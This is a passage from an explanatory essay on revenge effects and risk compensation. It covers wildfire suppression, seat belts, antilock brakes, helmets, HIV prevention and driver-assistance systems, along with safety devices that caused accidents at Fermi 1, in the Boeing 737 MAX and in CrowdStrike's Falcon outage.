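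In some dry forests, fire suppression has probably been followed by an increase in severely burned land, the opposite of its purpose, but only fairly recently. It is much less certain how much of that increase firefighters caused.

### Shrubland, high forests and climate

Fuel accumulation explains little where severe fire is normal. High-elevation spruce and fir forests and many lodgepole pine forests naturally burn severely at long intervals, and a century of firefighting may not have delayed even one such fire. In the high forests of the Sierra Nevada, the severity of fires between 1984 and 2009 did not differ significantly from its level before 1850.

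Chaparral, the dense shrubland on many southern Californian hills, also burns intensely by nature. People start so many fires there that, despite fire crews' efforts, much of it burns more often than it used to, so it has little surplus fuel. Its fires are so destructive mainly because of strong, dry winds and because people have built many homes where it burns, as they have on floodplains behind levees.

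Donovan reports that the Forest Service's average yearly spending on fire suppression rose from $69 million in 1970–1974 to $666 million in 1998–2002, before adjusting for inflation, while the area burned each year rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million hectares. Like the rise in American flood losses after 1928, these increases don't show that the spending backfired.

Weather is a large part of the explanation. Calkin and colleagues found that the average area burned on Forest Service land rose around 1987 from 285,000 acres a year to over a million. Fuel had been building up gradually for decades, so it can't explain such a sudden jump by itself. They attribute the jump to a shift in the weather towards longer and more intense wet periods, when plants grow, and dry periods, when those plants turn into fuel.

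The area burned severely each year in western US forests grew even more, increasing eightfold between 1985 and 2017 (Parks, 2025, *Intensifying Fire Season Aridity Portends Ongoing Expansion of Severe Wildfire*). Abatzoglou and Williams (2016) estimated in *Impact of Anthropogenic Climate Change on Wildfire Across Western US Forests* that human-caused warming had nearly doubled the forest area burned since 1984. That would make warming responsible for almost half of the area burned, including both mild and severe fire.

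We can't attribute the other half to firefighting. Much of that land would have burned in any climate, and fuel and weather worsen each other's effects. *Extreme Weather Magnifies the Effects of Forest Structure on Wildfire* (2025) estimated that thinning a forest from 200 trees per hectare to 100 lowers the probability of severe fire from 66% to 47% in mild weather, and from 85% to 57% in hot, dry and windy weather. Some of the damage therefore happened only because of both the warming and the dense forest.

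### Burning and thinning on purpose

If the loss of mild fires is part of the problem, bringing them back should help. In prescribed burning, crews light a fire in weather calm and damp enough for them to control it. They can also thin a forest by cutting its smaller trees. *Tamm review* (Davis, Peeler and colleagues, 2024) pooled 40 studies that compared treated and untreated land after a wildfire.

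| Treatment | Average change in wildfire severity |
|---|---|
| Thinning and prescribed burning | −72% |
| Prescribed burning alone | −62% |
| Thinning, with the cut wood burned in piles or removed | −62% |
| Thinning alone | −27% (not statistically significant) |

Thinning can also have a revenge effect. In 40% of the observations of thinning alone, the thinned land burned more severely than untreated land, probably because crews had left branches and treetops on the ground. Treatments up to ten years old reduced fire severity by 66% on average, but older ones reduced it by only 28%.

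Kelp, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of recent prescribed burning and land management on wildfire burn severity*, found a much smaller reduction in severity of 16% across the western United States. The studies that Davis and colleagues pooled measured severity in many ways, from scorched branches to satellite images, so the percentages are hard to compare. Kelp and colleagues also found that prescribed burning reduced total smoke by 14%, even counting smoke from the prescribed fires. Treatments near homes, where people most want protection, were less effective.

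Treated land can also stop a fire from spreading. In *Wildfire damages and the cost-effective role of forest fuel treatments* (2026), Strabo, Reimer and Bryan compared how fires behaved when they reached treated and untreated forest, allowing for weather and firefighting. They estimated that each dollar spent on treatment prevented $3.73 of damage. According to Grist, they studied 285 wildfires and found that treatments cut the total area burned by 36% and the area burned at moderate to high severity by 26%.

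If those two percentages share a baseline, the share of the remaining area that burned moderately to severely rose by about a sixth. The arithmetic is the same as in the firefighting example, and the increase would be a poor reason to stop treating forests.

The evidence on prescribed burning is mixed. *Trends and Gaps in Prescribed Burning Research* (2025) describes one analysis in which it gave houses a little protection and another, using the full dataset, that linked it to more crown fires and more lost houses. Prescribed fires also sometimes escape. The Cerro Grande fire began as a prescribed burn in the Jemez Mountains in 2000 and destroyed more than 200 homes in Los Alamos.

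The treated area is also small. By mid-May 2026, the Forest Service had burned just over 1 million of its almost 200 million acres that year, according to OPB's *New burn bans and Trump's battle with immigration and DEI are impacting forest fires* (2026). If it burned a different million acres every year and the benefit lasted ten years, about 5% of its land would be protected at any time. Many of its forests don't need frequent fire, but Davis and colleagues still think managers will probably have to let wildfires burn over large areas in moderate weather.

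### The return to full suppression

Federal policy has since moved the other way. When the Forest Service sent out new instructions in 2025, Pyne told KQED that the letter was "full of wiggle room" and so did not restore the 10 a.m. rule. The instructions for 2026 leave less wiggle room. In April, the Interior Department told its staff to presume full suppression of every wildfire and to stop prescribed burning past a certain point in the season without explicit approval. The Forest Service's chief, Tom Schultz, also promised full suppression of every unplanned fire, according to *Tom Schultz outlines 2026 Forest Service fire strategy* (2026) in Fire & Safety Journal Americas.

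The Interior Department has also taken the final say on whether to let a fire burn for the good of the forest away from its land managers. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reports that fire officials at the new US Wildland Fire Service now decide. They may well be more cautious about letting fires burn, since people will blame them if a fire they allowed to burn destroys a town, but probably not if a fire they put out leads to a worse one 20 years later.

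Officials say a hot, dry winter left much of the West too parched to risk letting fires burn. That is a reasonable argument for a single summer, since a fire left to burn in June might be uncontrollable by August, and one more year of suppression adds little fuel. It is a weaker argument for a permanent policy. Crews were already stopping about 99% of fires before they reached 300 acres, so the stricter orders mostly affect fires that managers would have let burn, which tend to be the milder ones.

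Suppression policy may also endanger fire crews. After four federal firefighters died in Colorado in June 2026, veterans told News From The States that officials' rhetoric might be pushing crews into aggressive tactics, though their comments don't establish that the policy caused the deaths.

Meanwhile, the Forest Service used prescribed burning on only about half as much land in 2025 as in 2023 or 2024. OPB's *Trump administration falls behind on wildfire prevention with risky fire season ahead* (2026) reports that the agency attributed the decline to its staff being mostly busy fighting fires and to unsuitable burning conditions in the Southeast. The agency had also lost 16% of its workforce by that summer.

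## Seat belts, brakes and helmets: taking more risk when protected

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected. It resembles the levee effect but can happen faster, since a driver can respond to new brakes on the first trip, while a town takes decades to spread across a floodplain. The idea is older than most car safety devices. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes an argument from the late 1930s that better brakes would not make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn the shorter stopping distance and keep the same relative margin.

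### Two theories of compensation

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the weaker theory in 1975. Drivers want to be safe, but they also want what he called "driving intensity", which includes speed and thrills, and getting more of one usually means giving up some of the other. A safer car lets them go faster at the same risk, so they will probably trade some of the added safety for speed.

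LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a textbook chapter, turns this into a small model:

driving intensity = safety features × accident risk

The driver chooses the accident risk, *x*, that maximises (1 − *x*) × driving intensity, where driving intensity is *x* × safety features. If safety features equal 1, the driver maximises (1 − *x*)*x*, which is highest when *x* is 50%. (The risk is unrealistically high to make the graph readable.) If safety features double, the driver maximises 2(1 − *x*)*x*, which is also highest at 50%. The driver therefore drives twice as intensively and is no safer. An engineer who assumed that people would drive as before would have expected the risk to fall to 25%, so the offset share is 100%.

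That result comes from the formula for the driver's preferences, and other preferences give other results. If the driver gains nothing from raising intensity above 0.75, doubling the safety features raises intensity from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the risk to 37.5%, an offset share of 50%. The offset share would be zero for a driver who was already going as fast as he liked, and it could exceed 100% for one who is keen enough on speed. Peltzman's theory is compatible with all of these results, so only data can show how large the offset is.

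The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a stronger theory, risk homeostasis, in 1982. He argued that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour to maintain it, as a thermostat does with temperature. If so, a safety device that doesn't change the target should have an offset share of about 100% once people learn how much it protects them.

Some of Wilde's evidence came from countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. When Sweden switched in 1967, road deaths fell, then returned to normal within about two years. In his debate with Robertson and Pless, *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, Wilde argued that drivers took extra care until they found that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. The temporary fall in deaths shows that people respond to danger they perceive, which Peltzman's theory also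 predicts, but it doesn't show that they aim for a fixed level of risk.

Road deaths per head in the United States fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, which is hard to reconcile with Wilde's theory. He could reply that Americans' target level of risk had fallen too, but unless someone measures that target separately, no death rate could count against the theory. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes et al. reported support from a simulation in which people overcompensated in some of their driving. However, a simulated crash hurts nobody, so people have much less reason to be careful than they do on real roads.

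### Peltzman's evidence and its critics

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy, windscreens that resist penetration, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without such features.

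Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, using its relationship with economic and other conditions, and compared this with the actual rate. He found no benefit and concluded that the offsets were "virtually complete", an offset share of about 100%. The trends over time suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants at the expense of more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. Padded dashboards don't protect pedestrians, so a rise in pedestrian deaths could be a sign of worse driving. But the pattern did not appear in his cross-sectional data, which compare different places at one time.

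Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined different kinds of deaths and used poor proxies for some of the causes. Motorcyclist deaths, for example, can rise because more people ride motorcycles, regardless of how car drivers behave. After accounting for motorcycles and removing the misleading proxies, Robertson found with Peltzman's model that regulation had reduced deaths. Pedestrian deaths had not changed. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with better data and found little or no compensation.

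Peltzman originally said that the lack of any effect on the death rate was the result he could put forward "most confidently" (quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). In Peltzman and Strong's later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the paper "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still defends the theory, and says the remaining argument is about how large the response is in particular cases.

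### How many lives belts save

The best evidence on seat belts comes from American states, which passed seat-belt laws at different times. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) compared death rates before and after these laws between 1983 and 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 5 to 9%. Laws that police can enforce only after stopping a driver for something else had smaller and less certain effects.

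The stronger laws also had a lasting benefit, with occupant deaths about 5% lower in the first year and more than 8% lower after four years or more. If drivers had been gradually returning to a target level of risk, the benefit should have shrunk. Most of Anderson and colleagues' models showed no clear rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but a few did, mainly those that gave more weight to populous states.

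To estimate from these results how much of the benefit was offset by riskier driving, we need to know how many people each law persuaded to wear a belt. Suppose a law raises belt use from 50% to 70%, and a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45%, as crash tests have suggested. Occupant deaths should then fall by about 12%. If they fell by only 5 to 9%, riskier driving would have offset between about a fifth and three-fifths of the benefit. But if the law raised belt use only to 60%, deaths should fall by about 6%, and there may be no offset. Cautious drivers may also be the first to obey. They have fewer crashes, so getting them to wear belts saves fewer lives, even if nobody drives any worse.

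Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, are more sceptical about belts. They point out that crash tests and police accident reports suggest belts cut deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of whole states suggest about 10%. Accident reports leave out everyone who avoided a crash, so they can't show whether people who wear belts crash more often. This is a serious weakness, but it may not explain the whole gap, because a seat belt law gets only some motorists to start wearing belts. Deaths across a state could therefore fall modestly even if the benefit to each of those motorists is much larger.

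The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that its vehicle standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. It estimates that belts alone saved about 15,000 lives in 2017. The agency calculates how many more people would have died in the crashes that happened, so its figures leave out any crashes caused by drivers taking more risk and are closer to the expected benefit than to the net benefit. Even so, about 36,000 people a year were dying on American roads at the time. To cancel out 40,000 prevented deaths, drivers would need to have roughly twice as many serious crashes as they would in unprotected cars, and the studies of belt laws don't suggest a response that large.

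### Antilock brakes

The strongest case that drivers can fully cancel a safety benefit by taking more risk comes from Munich, where researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. These brakes keep the wheels turning, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. Over three years, the two groups crashed at about the same rate, though they had different kinds of crashes. An earlier study had predicted that fitting the brakes to every car in Germany would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%. If the taxis should have had a similar reduction, about 100% of the expected benefit was offset.

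Wilde concluded that drivers with antilock brakes took more risks because they relied on the brakes to save them. Random assignment makes this more convincing, because reckless drivers could not choose the better brakes. But taxi drivers can earn more by finishing trips sooner, so they may compensate more than most people. Also, the prediction was about severe crashes, whereas the trial counted all crashes.

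Evidence from other vehicles is mixed. A 2004 analysis found that antilock brakes reduced crashes between vehicles by 18% but increased run-off-road crashes by 35%. Some drivers may have been going too fast, and others may have steered off the road in an emergency because their wheels no longer locked. In 2010, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that motorcycles with antilock brakes were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash than models without them, though careful riders may be more likely to buy motorcycles with antilock brakes.

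An earlier study by Winston, Maheshri and a colleague found that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. That fits Tenner's view that compensation may be strongest while a device is new. Researchers disagree, however, about whether airbags changed how people drove or aggressive drivers bought the cars that had them.

### Bicycle helmets

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, tested whether a helmet could affect people who did not think of it as protection. They told 80 volunteers that the experiment would track their eye movements, then fixed a prop eye tracker to a bicycle helmet for some and a baseball cap for the others. Each volunteer inflated 30 balloons on a screen, earning more pretend money with every pump but losing it all if the balloon burst.

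Volunteers in helmets pumped the balloons that didn't burst an average of 40.4 times, compared with 31.1 for those in caps. The helmet group also scored higher on a questionnaire about seeking thrills and new experiences. Their anxiety did not change, so the difference wasn't simply due to feeling calmer.

A helmet offers no protection against a balloon bursting on a screen, so the volunteers had no added protection to compensate for. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet brought safety to mind without the volunteers noticing. Psychologists have had trouble reproducing many effects of this kind. *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control* (Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) used a different gambling game and did not find that people in helmets generally took more risks.

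There is little sign of compensation on real bicycles. In one experiment that Gamble and Walker describe, people rode down a steep hill with and without a helmet. Those who usually wore one rode more cautiously without it, while those who usually didn't rode the same way when they put one on. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (Büth, Barbour and Abdel-Aty, 2023) cites a systematic review that found little or no support for the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks; if anything, helmeted cyclists rode more carefully.

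Büth and colleagues also report a review of 55 studies in which cyclists who crashed wearing a helmet had 60% lower odds of a serious head injury. Like the seat belt studies based on accident reports, these studies don't measure how often people crash. But if a helmet reduces the risk in each crash by about 60%, its wearer would need to crash two and a half times as often to lose the benefit.

Other road users might take more risk around a cyclist who wears a helmet. Walker measured how much room 2,500 vehicles left when overtaking him on his bicycle. The gap averaged 1.2 to 1.3 metres, and was about 8.5 centimetres smaller when he wore a helmet. Another researcher reanalysed the data and argued that the difference did not matter for safety, since drivers still left more than a metre.

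### HIV prevention

Trials of HIV prevention are especially useful because they measure infections as well as behaviour. *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* (2009) reviews three randomised trials, in Kenya, South Africa and Uganda, in which circumcision reduced men's risk of catching HIV from women by about 60%. The trials found little or no increase in risky sex. Men know whether they have been circumcised, so the 60% reduction already includes the effect of any change in their behaviour.

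The men also received intensive health education and could not yet be sure that circumcision worked, so risk compensation might be greater in an ordinary programme. According to the review's models, riskier behaviour would have little effect on the wider epidemic if it were confined to circumcised men and their partners. The benefit of circumcision would be much smaller if everyone took more risks because they believed HIV had become less of a threat.

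Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a drug that people take to avoid catching HIV, raises a similar worry. *Give PrEP a chance* (Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina, 2019) describes a systematic review that found the drug effective and found no evidence of risk compensation in the trials. Studies closer to everyday use suggest that some men have more sex without condoms, though these may mostly be men who were already having sex without them. Diagnoses of other sexually transmitted infections have risen among users, partly because PrEP clinics test for them more often.

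Those infections matter, but PrEP is meant to prevent HIV, so an increase in them is a side effect. Having sex with less fear of HIV is also a benefit people want from the drug, just as drivers want to get home sooner. Rojas Castro and colleagues found no evidence that changes in behaviour had undermined protection against HIV, and they want researchers to stop treating risk compensation as an argument against offering prevention.

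### Driver-assistance systems

Many new cars warn drivers of danger or brake for them. In *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023), Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues matched every speeding ticket that the Israeli police issued in 2018 to about 2.6 million cars of 6,318 models. They looked at three systems, which warn drivers when they drift out of their lane, get too close to the car ahead or approach a pedestrian. Models with these systems received about 11 to 14% more speeding tickets.

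When Vertlib and colleagues took parking tickets into account, the link held only for car models whose drivers got many of them. They interpret this as compensation by people who are already inclined to break rules. But the study compares car models, so it can't show that any driver sped up after getting the warnings. Cars with the systems are probably newer and more powerful, and the analysis did not adjust for the cars' age or engine power. The study also didn't measure crashes, so it can't show what share of the safety benefit was lost to riskier driving.

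Vertlib and colleagues cite a simulation in which the systems were up to about 50% less effective than in ideal conditions but still prevented 13 to 30% of crashes. Compensation accounts for only part of the shortfall, which also reflects the systems' technical limits and drivers who don't use them. Another study they cite found that older drivers with collision warnings drove for many more hours and much farther than before. That could be a repeating effect, in which each mile becomes safer but people drive more of them, though the extra driving may be what those drivers wanted.

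Maheshri and Winston describe more direct evidence from a 2025 study they wrote with a colleague. Manufacturers had added assistance systems to different versions of otherwise identical cars at different times, so the versions could be compared. Maheshri and Winston consider the results credible evidence that even low levels of automation can reduce accidents and deaths. They expect fully self-driving cars to remove most of the problem because passengers won't choose the speed, though they will still decide where and when to travel.

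### When people compensate more

People are more likely to compensate for protection they notice. The road-safety researcher James Hedlund made this a rule in 2000: "If I don't know it's there, I won't compensate for a safety measure." A driver notices better brakes at every junction but may never learn that the steering column is designed to collapse in a crash. Gamble and Walker's experiment may be an exception, since their volunteers didn't think of the helmet as safety equipment, but the result would need firmer replication to overturn the rule.

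People also need something to gain from the extra risk. A taxi driver with better brakes can earn more fares by driving faster. A cyclist who is already pedalling as hard as is comfortable can't go much faster just because they have a helmet, and a driver stuck in traffic has little reason to take more risk because of a seat belt.

Taking more risk when protected is most dangerous when other people bear the harm. A driver who speeds up gets a quicker trip but puts pedestrians, who gain nothing, in more danger. The public would be in the same position as those pedestrians if AI developers took more risks because their safeguards had improved. In 2018, about a fifth of those who died on American roads were outside a motor vehicle. Suppose 100 people would die without a new device, 80 of them in cars and 20 on foot, and the device cuts occupants' risk of dying in a crash by 10%. If people drove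 as before, it would save eight occupants and no pedestrians.

| Increase in crashes | Deaths in cars | Deaths on foot | Total deaths | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 20 | 92 | 0% |
| 5% | 75.6 | 21 | 96.6 | 58% |
| 10% | 79.2 | 22 | 101.2 | 115% |

If crashes rise by 10%, total deaths go up, but people in cars are still slightly safer than before, so drivers have no selfish reason to slow down. A reversal is much harder to produce with a more effective device. If the device cut occupants' risk by 45%, crashes would have to rise by more than 56% before total deaths exceeded 100.

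## Safety devices that cause accidents themselves

A safety device can cause an accident even if nobody changes their behaviour, as people do in risk compensation. The device is one more part that can break, act at the wrong moment or interfere with other parts. An airbag can kill a small passenger in a crash she would otherwise have survived, and a guardrail can hinder an AI agent's legitimate work.

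The danger is greater when the device can override the rest of the system, as many protective devices must. Automatic brakes have to work even when the driver hasn't seen the obstacle, so a fault can make them stop a car in the middle of a motorway. A faulty alarm usually does less damage because people can ignore it.

### A loose plate at Fermi 1

Fermi 1, a nuclear reactor in Michigan, was cooled by liquid sodium that flowed into a chamber below the core and then up past the fuel. Late in the design, someone worried that if the core melted, the molten fuel would collect at the bottom and restart the chain reaction. The designers added a cone to spread the fuel out, and covered its sides with six triangular plates of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point.

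Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, describes how the operators missed several warnings. In June 1966, the sodium leaving one fuel element was 20 to 25% hotter than that leaving others. By August the gap was 40 to 47%. The operators suspected faulty thermometers, so they moved four fuel elements to see whether the high readings would move too. On 5 October, radiation alarms went off as they were raising the power, and they shut the reactor down. Two fuel assemblies had partly melted. A zirconium plate had come loose and, according to the nuclear engineer Touran (2022), blocked about 97% of the coolant flow to them.

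Early press reports blamed the blockage on a beer can left by construction workers. Finding all the loose metal took more than two years. Workers removed one bent plate in March 1968 and found a second that November, after draining the sodium. Costello (1969), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, judged the second more likely to have caused the blockage because of its broad, flat surface. To free the other four plates, workers melted the screw heads with an electric arc.

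The accident released no abnormal radioactivity outside the plant, but the reactor stayed shut for three years and nine months, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Fermi*. Before it restarted, engineers put guards on the fuel inlets to keep debris from blocking them and installed new monitoring instruments. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the guards a safety improvement and approved the restart.

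Nobody replaced the plates. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* explains that engineers had since concluded that the accident the plates guarded against, a complete loss of coolant flow, was impossible. If they were right, the plates had no expected benefit to offset the harm of the partial meltdown. The designers didn't know this when they added the plates, but Lochbaum argues that they could have prevented the meltdown by asking what would happen if a plate came loose.

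### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and tests showed that the engines would affect how the plane handled when its nose was high. US rules don't allow the controls to become lighter as a plane approaches a stall, in which the wings lose lift, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

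*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), says MCAS was meant to satisfy the handling rules and to make the 737 MAX fly so much like older 737s that their pilots would not need simulator training. This is a narrower purpose than preventing stalls, though people often call MCAS an anti-stall system.

MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the plane. On older 737s, pilots could stop the tail from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the control column. Boeing disabled this feature while MCAS was active because MCAS had to work when pilots were pulling back. Pilots could still move the tail with switches on the column, but if the sensor kept showing a high angle, MCAS would start again five seconds later.

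In October 2018, mechanics fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read about 21° too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew cut power to the motor that moves the tail. They landed safely in Jakarta, with help from an extra pilot travelling in the cockpit. The captain reported some of the faulty readings in the plane's log but left out the stall warning and the trouble with the tail.

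Another crew took off in the same plane the next morning, 29 October. The captain countered MCAS repeatedly, then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much correction the plane needed. The first officer corrected too little. The force needed on the column rose to 103 pounds, and the plane dived into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

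On 10 March 2019, another sensor failure set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The SKYbrary aviation safety database entry *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records that all 157 people on board died. Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. The flight-tracking service Flightradar24 reports that the Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS as the probable cause, and that American and French investigators, unusually, published separate comments. The Indonesian report also blamed the badly calibrated sensor, the incomplete log and the lack of training.

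Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so the rules did not require a detailed analysis of how it might happen. In the simulator, Boeing did not test repeated activations, and it tested a tail movement of only 0.6°, although MCAS could move the tail by 2.5° at low speed. After the crashes, Boeing changed the software so that MCAS works only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than pilots can counter with the column.

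### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software detects and blocks attacks on computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor every program and start before malicious software does. A crash in the kernel stops the whole computer, unlike a crash in an ordinary program, which usually leaves the rest of the computer working.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a miscount. In February 2024, the company added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition of this detection method listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. The tests missed the error because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the 21st input, so the software never had to read that input. The first updates sent to customers also used a wildcard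 there.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out an update to its Falcon security software that needed a value for a 21st input. Its checking tool had approved the update on the assumption that all 21 inputs would be there. On customers' computers the list was shorter, so Falcon tried to read past the end of it and crashed Windows. The update affected over 8.5 million machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Ten days later, the number of Windows machines running Falcon online was back to about 99% of its usual level. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes breakdowns in transport networks and financial markets.

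CrowdStrike corrected the count, added a check that stops the software from reading past the end of the list, and began testing every input with specific values. It also started releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. If the first stage covers 1% of machines, a similar mistake would crash about 85,000 computers before anyone stopped it. But the other 99% would wait longer for the protection against new attacks that rapid updates were meant to provide.

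Whether the outage was a revenge effect depends on how one defines Falcon's purpose. If customers bought it only to keep intruders out, the outage was a side effect. But hospitals and airlines also use security software to prevent attacks from shutting down their computers, and on 19 July Falcon itself shut computers down.

### When a device is worth having

A safety device has a net benefit if

accidents prevented > accidents caused

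This assumes that the accidents are about equally serious. If they aren't, the comparison should use deaths or some other measure of harm.

Suppose an airline fleet makes 10 million flights a year, and ten of them would crash in a way that a new device could prevent. The device prevents eight of these crashes. It also activates by mistake on 100 flights a year, and the crew recovers on all but two, which crash. The device therefore prevents a net six crashes a year, and its offset share, the crashes it causes divided by the crashes it prevents, is 25%.

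| Crews that recover | Crashes caused | Net benefit | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| 92% | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| 90% | 10 | −2 | 125% |

A fairly small drop in the recovery rate makes a very useful device harmful, even though the device is no less reliable. The result also depends on how common the original danger is. If better training cut the ten crashes to one, the device would prevent only 0.8 crashes a year and still cause two. The offset share would be 250%, so removing the device would be safer.

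MCAS almost certainly failed this test. Boeing told investigators that 737s had 25 stall warnings during or shortly after take-off in 17 years, mostly because of faulty angle sensors. That is about one for every 10 million flight hours. On older 737s, the crew had to handle a false warning and unreliable instruments, but the software didn't push the nose down. On the MAX, a false reading set off MCAS on three known flights, and two of them crashed.

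To save more lives than it took, MCAS would have had to prevent more than two equally deadly crashes in the plane's first two years of service. That is very unlikely, because the system was designed for steep angles that airline pilots seldom reach.

A similar calculation for Falcon would require knowing how many attacks it stopped and how much damage they would have done. It may well have prevented more harm over the years than it caused in July 2024.

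### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general reason to expect designers to underestimate the accidents that a safeguard causes. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so people have little time to step in. Tenner used tight coupling to explain revenge effects. In a passage Merrill quotes, Tenner summarised Perrow as saying that the relationships between parts make so-called operator error inevitable.

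Adding a safeguard makes such a system more complex. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and an eleventh part adds ten more. Most of those pairs will never cause trouble, but designers have to work out which ones might. At Fermi 1, the plates and the fuel inlets had unrelated jobs, so it was easy to overlook that a plate could block an inlet.

Two safeguards can also conflict when both are working. Kroll and colleagues mention a mid-air collision that raised the question of whether pilots must obey an automatic collision-avoidance system. This appears to be the 2002 crash over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people. One crew received an automatic instruction to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller, and the other plane also descended, as its own system had instructed.

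Many of these accidents look preventable, which weakens Perrow's argument. Engineers knew that angle sensors sometimes fail, and KNKT concluded that Boeing should have foreseen the problem. Checking that a program doesn't read past the end of a list is a standard precaution. Kroll and colleagues argue that people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters, but that organisations failed to act on them.

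Perrow could reply that the fatal combination is obvious only in hindsight, because beforehand someone would have to pick it out from thousands of harmless ones. That is a fair point about Fermi 1, but it applies less to MCAS, where a single faulty sensor was enough to trigger the system. Perrow's argument is a good reason to look for new ways a safeguard could cause accidents, but even if some accidents are inevitable, the safeguard may still prevent more than it causes.

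### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, helps explain why people may fail to recover when a device goes wrong. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people to do the parts that can't be automated, which tend to be the hardest. The operator also has to take over when the automation fails. By then, she may not know what the machine has been doing, and she may be out of practice, especially if the automation has worked well.

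Kroll and colleagues discuss a self-driving Uber car that struck and killed a woman with a bicycle in 2018. Uber had put a safety driver behind the wheel as a backup, but someone who has watched a car drive itself for hours is poorly prepared to take over within a second or two. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the woman.

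Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots in a similar way. Following official guidance, Boeing assumed they would respond to a fault within three seconds and then correct the plane fully. The crew that landed safely in Jakarta pulled back on the column within three seconds, but took three minutes and 40 seconds to understand what was wrong. Neither crew could have looked up MCAS, because the manuals left it out.

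The standard method that Boeing used also left human error out of its probability calculations, even when the pilots were the last protection against a failure. In the example above, that would mean assuming a recovery rate of 100%, so the device would appear to cause no crashes, however often it activated by mistake.

Bainbridge suggested giving operators regular time at the controls, or practice in a simulator. Simulators are more useful for faults that instructors know about than for failures nobody has thought of. Boeing built MCAS partly to avoid simulator training, so the company had a commercial incentive not to teach pilots about the system.

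### High-reliability organisations and air safety

Some researchers reject Perrow's pessimism because certain organisations run complex, dangerous systems with few serious accidents. In the 1980s, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, and called them high-reliability organisations. As Kroll and colleagues describe this research, such organisations can stay safe even with imperfect equipment. They value maintenance, investigate small irregularities, and try to learn from mistakes instead of just punishing whoever made them. They also use backups and cross-checks, and watch for the new problems these can create.

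Air travel is the best evidence for this view. Airliners have become much more automated since the 1960s, yet the rate of fatal accidents per flight has fallen by more than 90%. Better engines, weather forecasts and training account for some of the improvement, so the decline doesn't measure the benefit of any one safety device. But if added safeguards usually made complex systems more dangerous, the effect should have appeared in aviation early on.

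The improvement depends on people reporting problems and acting on them. The operators of Fermi 1 had four months of warning from the sodium temperatures. A Lion Air crew nearly lost control of the plane the night before the accident, but the mechanics never learned about the most alarming part. A high-reliability organisation might have prevented both accidents without changing the design, although relying on good habits to make up for a dangerous design is risky.

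Some faults produce no near misses before they cause an accident. CrowdStrike's earlier updates worked normally because none of them used the 21st input, so even a very attentive company would have had nothing to investigate. It would have had to find the error by testing that input, or limit the damage by sending the update to a few machines first.

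## How often technologies and policies reverse their purpose

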